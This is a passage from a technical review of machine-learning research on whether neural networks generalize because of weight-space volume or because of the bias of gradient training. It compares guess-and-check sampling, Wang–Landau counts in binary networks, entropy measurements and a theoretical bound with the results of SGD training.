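Sampling actual networks at random avoids the Gaussian approximation but works only with very little data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried it in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) with a procedure called guess and check, which draws all the weights at random and keeps the network if it makes no training errors. Peleg and Hein (2024), who dispute the results in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, report that Chiang and colleagues found similar test accuracy in guessed and SGD-trained networks with the same normalized loss. Chiang and colleagues concluded that networks generalize mainly because of their architecture and that the bias of SGD is secondary.

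Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per method. Each network was a LeNet (a small convolutional network) that correctly classified 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Starting weights for SGD | Average test accuracy, SGD | Average test accuracy, guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 (Chiang and colleagues) | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| Standard (Kaiming), scaled to the size of each layer | 96.3% | About the same as above |

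The scale of the starting weights doesn't affect guessing, because in a ReLU network it changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted labels. It has a large effect on SGD, because weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs. Once the network has no training errors, the cross-entropy loss is therefore already low, the gradients are tiny and training practically stops. Each labelling has the same volume in both rows of the table, but SGD reaches very different networks, so volume alone could not have predicted both rows.

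The other dispute is over how to normalize the loss. Scaling up the weights of a correct classifier drives its cross-entropy loss toward zero without changing any predicted label, so the scale must be removed before networks can be compared by loss. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). This product is an upper limit on how fast the outputs can change with the input, but the limit can become looser as layers get wider. For example, the Frobenius norm of a k-by-k identity matrix is √k, although the matrix stretches no input. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they measured on the training and test images. At a fixed normalized loss, guessed networks improved with width under Chiang and colleagues' normalization but got worse with width under Peleg and Hein's. Peleg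 and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalization.

Accuracy alone does not settle the comparison, because SGD keeps lowering the loss after reaching zero training error. Its networks might do better because they fit the data with a larger margin, while the volume hypothesis only compares regions with equally low loss. Peleg and Hein partly address this by testing SGD after a single epoch, when its normalized losses were similar to those of guessed networks. Its average accuracy at a given loss was still higher. They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit the data, and it improved the test accuracy in almost every case. They conclude that the functions SGD prefers occupy a small part of the volume with zero training error.

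Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but guessed networks had about the same accuracy at every width, and the chance that a guess fits the data also stayed constant. Guessed networks got worse with depth, while networks trained with SGD got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. Their experiments used two-class problems with at most 32 training images, and they do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

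Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, changed the architecture instead of the optimizer. They replicated the result of Chiang and colleagues after replacing the cross-entropy loss with squared error, but could not after replacing the network with an "unbiased learner", an architecture designed to lack the usual preference for simple functions. They argue that randomly sampled solutions are good because of the parameterization, not the loss. Any claim about how much volume the generalizing functions occupy therefore depends on the parameterization.

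### The Wang–Landau algorithm

Guess and check cannot handle ten classes or hundreds of images, because a random labelling that is right with probability one tenth per image fits 300 images with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001 to count a system's states at each energy, estimates the relative sizes of such rare sets of weights without relying on random guesses to find them.

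Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, so that volume is simply a count. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The algorithm estimates g with a random walk:

1. Set g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), start an empty tally of visits, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
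3. Accept the flip with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise go back to the old weights.
4. Multiply g by f at the pair where the walk now stands, and add one visit to the tally there.
5. Once the visits are nearly even, for example when the least visited pair has at least 80 percent of the average, replace f with √f, clear the tally and continue.
6. Stop when ln f has fallen to 2⁻¹⁷.

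Suppose that 999 weight settings give one pair of accuracies and a single setting gives another. An ordinary random walk would spend about 99.9 percent of its time at the first pair. In this method, each visit to a pair raises its g, which makes the walk less likely to return there. The walk visits both pairs equally often only once the first pair's g is 999 times the second's, so the final values of g give the ratio of the volumes. Reducing f makes later corrections smaller and the estimate more precise.

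Each step requires computing the accuracy on all the training and test images, so Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks in parallel. Each walk covered part of the range of accuracies, and walks with overlapping ranges sometimes swapped their weights. They considered only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy inside a window 10 percentage points wide around the peak. The longest run took 645 hours, about 27 days.

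### Volume at equal training loss

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) applied the same idea to ordinary continuous weights in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. They treat each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as the system's energy. Entropy is then the logarithm of the volume of weight space that has a given training loss and test accuracy. Changing one weight at a time becomes too slow for networks with tens of thousands of weights, so for tasks with real-world data they simulated molecular dynamics, which moves all the weights at once using forces computed from the gradient of the loss. Because this method needs derivatives, they replaced test accuracy with a smooth approximation.

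The volume would be infinite without limits on the weights, so Yang and colleagues kept every weight between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the width of the network. They report that other reasonable limits do not change the results qualitatively. At each training loss, they took the test performance with the highest entropy, or the average over all states, and compared it with the test performance of 40 to 200 training runs that had reached the same loss.

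| Task | Weights | Training examples | Typical random state compared with the trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-colour spiral | 116 | 40 | Clearly more accurate |
| House prices | 6,661 | 730 | Lower test error |
| MNIST digits | 362 | 250 | 76% against 68% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 43,604 | 2,500 | More accurate |
| Polymer properties | 38,501 | about 450 | Slightly better or equal |
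| Spiral regression, width 1,000 | 1,005,001 | 250 | No advantage |

The last row is an exception because the advantage of the random states shrank and finally vanished as Yang and colleagues widened the spiral regression network from 30 to 1,000 units per layer. In this task they compared the random states with Adam, because SGD did much worse, so the row is not strictly comparable with the others. The same trend appeared, less completely, on the house prices, the digits and the polymers. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), an earlier study of small networks, also found that high-entropy states were much more accurate than typical trained ones. The accuracy of the high-entropy states rose with depth, contrary to what Peleg and Hein saw with guessed networks.

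Yang and colleagues argue that their result explains why training finds solutions that generalize, since those solutions occupy more of weight space. The result also shows that in most of their tasks, SGD's probability of reaching a region was not proportional to the region's volume. If it had been, SGD's average accuracy on MNIST at that loss would have been about 76 percent, not 68. Peleg and Hein, by contrast, found that SGD did better than would be expected from volume alone. In both cases the density term changes the average accuracy by 8 points or more.

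A check on the MNIST network suggests that time is part of the reason. Yang and colleagues simulated the motion of the weights at a low temperature, with random kicks that let the system settle into equilibrium. The test accuracy slowly rose towards 76 percent. It rose even among moments when the training loss was between 0.04 and 0.041, so a better fit was not the only cause. Training runs of ordinary length end long before such an equilibrium.

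### Results for binary networks

Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile the two findings. They noted that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, and they classed the experiments of Yang and colleagues as using many, so they measured volumes for 30, 300 and 600 images. Their base network has one convolutional layer and 75,958 weights, the deeper one has a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and the wider one has 151,862 weights. They trained the same networks using BinaryConnect, which computes the outputs with binary weights, and Adam's update rule, with either the full training set at every step (GD) or small batches (SGD).

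Each cell gives the test accuracy in percent for random sampling, GD and SGD, in that order. The figure for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among the sampled networks that fit the training data perfectly.

| Training images | Base | Deeper | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 |
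| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient training did better than random sampling in every cell. Between 30 and 300 images, its lead shrank in all twelve comparisons, from 17–30 points to 6–17 points. Between 300 and 600 images, the lead shrank in eight comparisons and grew in four, by 0.6 to 4.3 points. Those increases may be noise, since repeated training runs varied by up to 10 points, but the results do not establish a steady decline beyond 300 images. The smallest lead at 600 images was 5.4 points.

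GD was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 settings, so the advantage over random sampling does not depend on the noise of small batches. Pakman and colleagues also found that, with more data, random networks that fit the data became more alike in test accuracy.

### Can the amount of data explain the conflict?

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient training dominates when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. Their own measurements fit this account, but it does not fully reconcile the earlier studies. Yang and colleagues found that random states did better than gradient training on MNIST with 250 images and on the spiral with 40 data points. But Pakman and colleagues found that, with 300 MNIST images, gradient training beat random sampling by 6.5 to 16.6 points in their networks.

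The size of the network relative to the data may also explain why the results differ. The MNIST network of Yang and colleagues had 1.4 weights per training image, while the smallest network of Pakman and colleagues had 127 even with 600 images. Greater width also favoured gradient training in several of these comparisons. It helped SGD but not guessing in the experiments of Peleg and Hein, and it removed the advantage of random states in those of Yang and colleagues. In the binary networks, SGD's lead was larger for the wider network than for the base network at both 300 and 600 images, but GD's lead was not always larger. None of the studies varied the ratio of weights to data on its own, and they also differ in other ways, such as whether the weights were binary or continuous.

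The studies also select random networks differently. Yang and colleagues matched the training loss, but Pakman and colleagues required only that every training image be classified correctly. Part of gradient training's advantage in the binary networks could therefore come from a lower loss rather than a bias toward some solutions over others that fit equally well.

Theory gives some reason to expect random sampling to work with enough data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, analyse a learner that picks uniformly at random from all weight settings that fit the training data to within a small tolerance, in a ReLU network of width W and depth D with weights between −M and M. Suppose that a smaller network of width w and depth d could also explain the data. Up to logarithmic factors, the chance that the learner's prediction for a new input is off by more than the tolerance is then at most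 proportional to

wdWD/n

where n is the number of training examples. The number of weights is roughly W²D, so when w and d are small the learner needs far fewer examples than a count of its weights would suggest. The proof shows that the small network can sit inside the large one in many ways, and that slightly changing the weights of each copy leaves the function almost unchanged. Together these copies have so much volume that they outweigh the solutions that generalize badly.

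This result concerns only volume, and the theorem makes no claim about where gradient descent ends. Madhow and Wang describe the learner as one that nobody could feasibly run. The bound is also likely to be uninformative with only a few hundred examples, because a bound on a probability is informative only below 1. For a network 64 units wide and 2 layers deep, with a target that a single unit could compute, the formula with its logarithms gives about 6 at n = 600, before including a constant that grows with the number of inputs.

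### Functions, accuracies and minima

These experiments and the volume estimates of earlier sections measure different sets of weights.

| Study | Set of weights | Distribution of the weights | Comparison with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues | All that fit the data and give the same test labels | Gaussian, very wide network | How often runs reach each function |
| Peleg and Hein | All that fit the data | Uniform in each layer | Average test accuracy |
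| Yang and colleagues | All with a given loss and test accuracy | Uniform in a box | Average test performance at equal loss |
| Pakman and colleagues | All that fit the data, by test accuracy | Uniform over +1 and −1 | Average test accuracy |
| Scherlis and Belrose | Neighbourhood of one trained network | Gaussian, as at initialization | None |

Only Mingard and colleagues compare the probability that training reaches an individual function with that function's volume. The studies that use accuracy test a consequence of the volume hypothesis. If training reached functions in proportion to their volume, gradient descent and random sampling would have the same average accuracy. A mismatch therefore counts against the strict version of the hypothesis, but a match does not establish it, because two methods can have the same accuracy and reach different functions. For example, Mingard and colleagues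 tested the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its average test error was 1.69 percent, between those of the Gaussian process and SGD, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8 percent of the SGD runs.

The total volume of all weight settings that compute a function includes every rescaled copy, such as (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the running example, so there is no need to choose among them. It also includes any separate minima that compute the same function, so solutions that are small but numerous, which Fan and colleagues suspected in modular arithmetic, are counted at their full combined volume. Binary networks don't have the rescaling problem, because multiplying a weight of +1 or −1 by any positive number other than 1 gives a forbidden value.

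The sum still depends on the distribution of the weights. For the loss with solutions at xy = 1 and xy = 3, a wider starting distribution brought the volumes of the two functions much closer together. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasonable changes to the distribution had little effect on the probabilities of functions in ReLU networks. A small effect is more likely in classification, because rescaling a layer doesn't change the labels. But Yang and colleagues sampled from a box that may not match the distribution from which their training runs started, so a mismatch between volume and training in their experiments could come from the choice of distribution as well as the path of training.

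Whether two networks count as the same function also depends on the test set. With 100 test images, they are the same function if they agree on all 100, even if they behave differently on every other input. A larger test set would separate such networks, but Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling its size roughly squares the number of samples needed, so 200 images would take about 10¹² training runs instead of a million.
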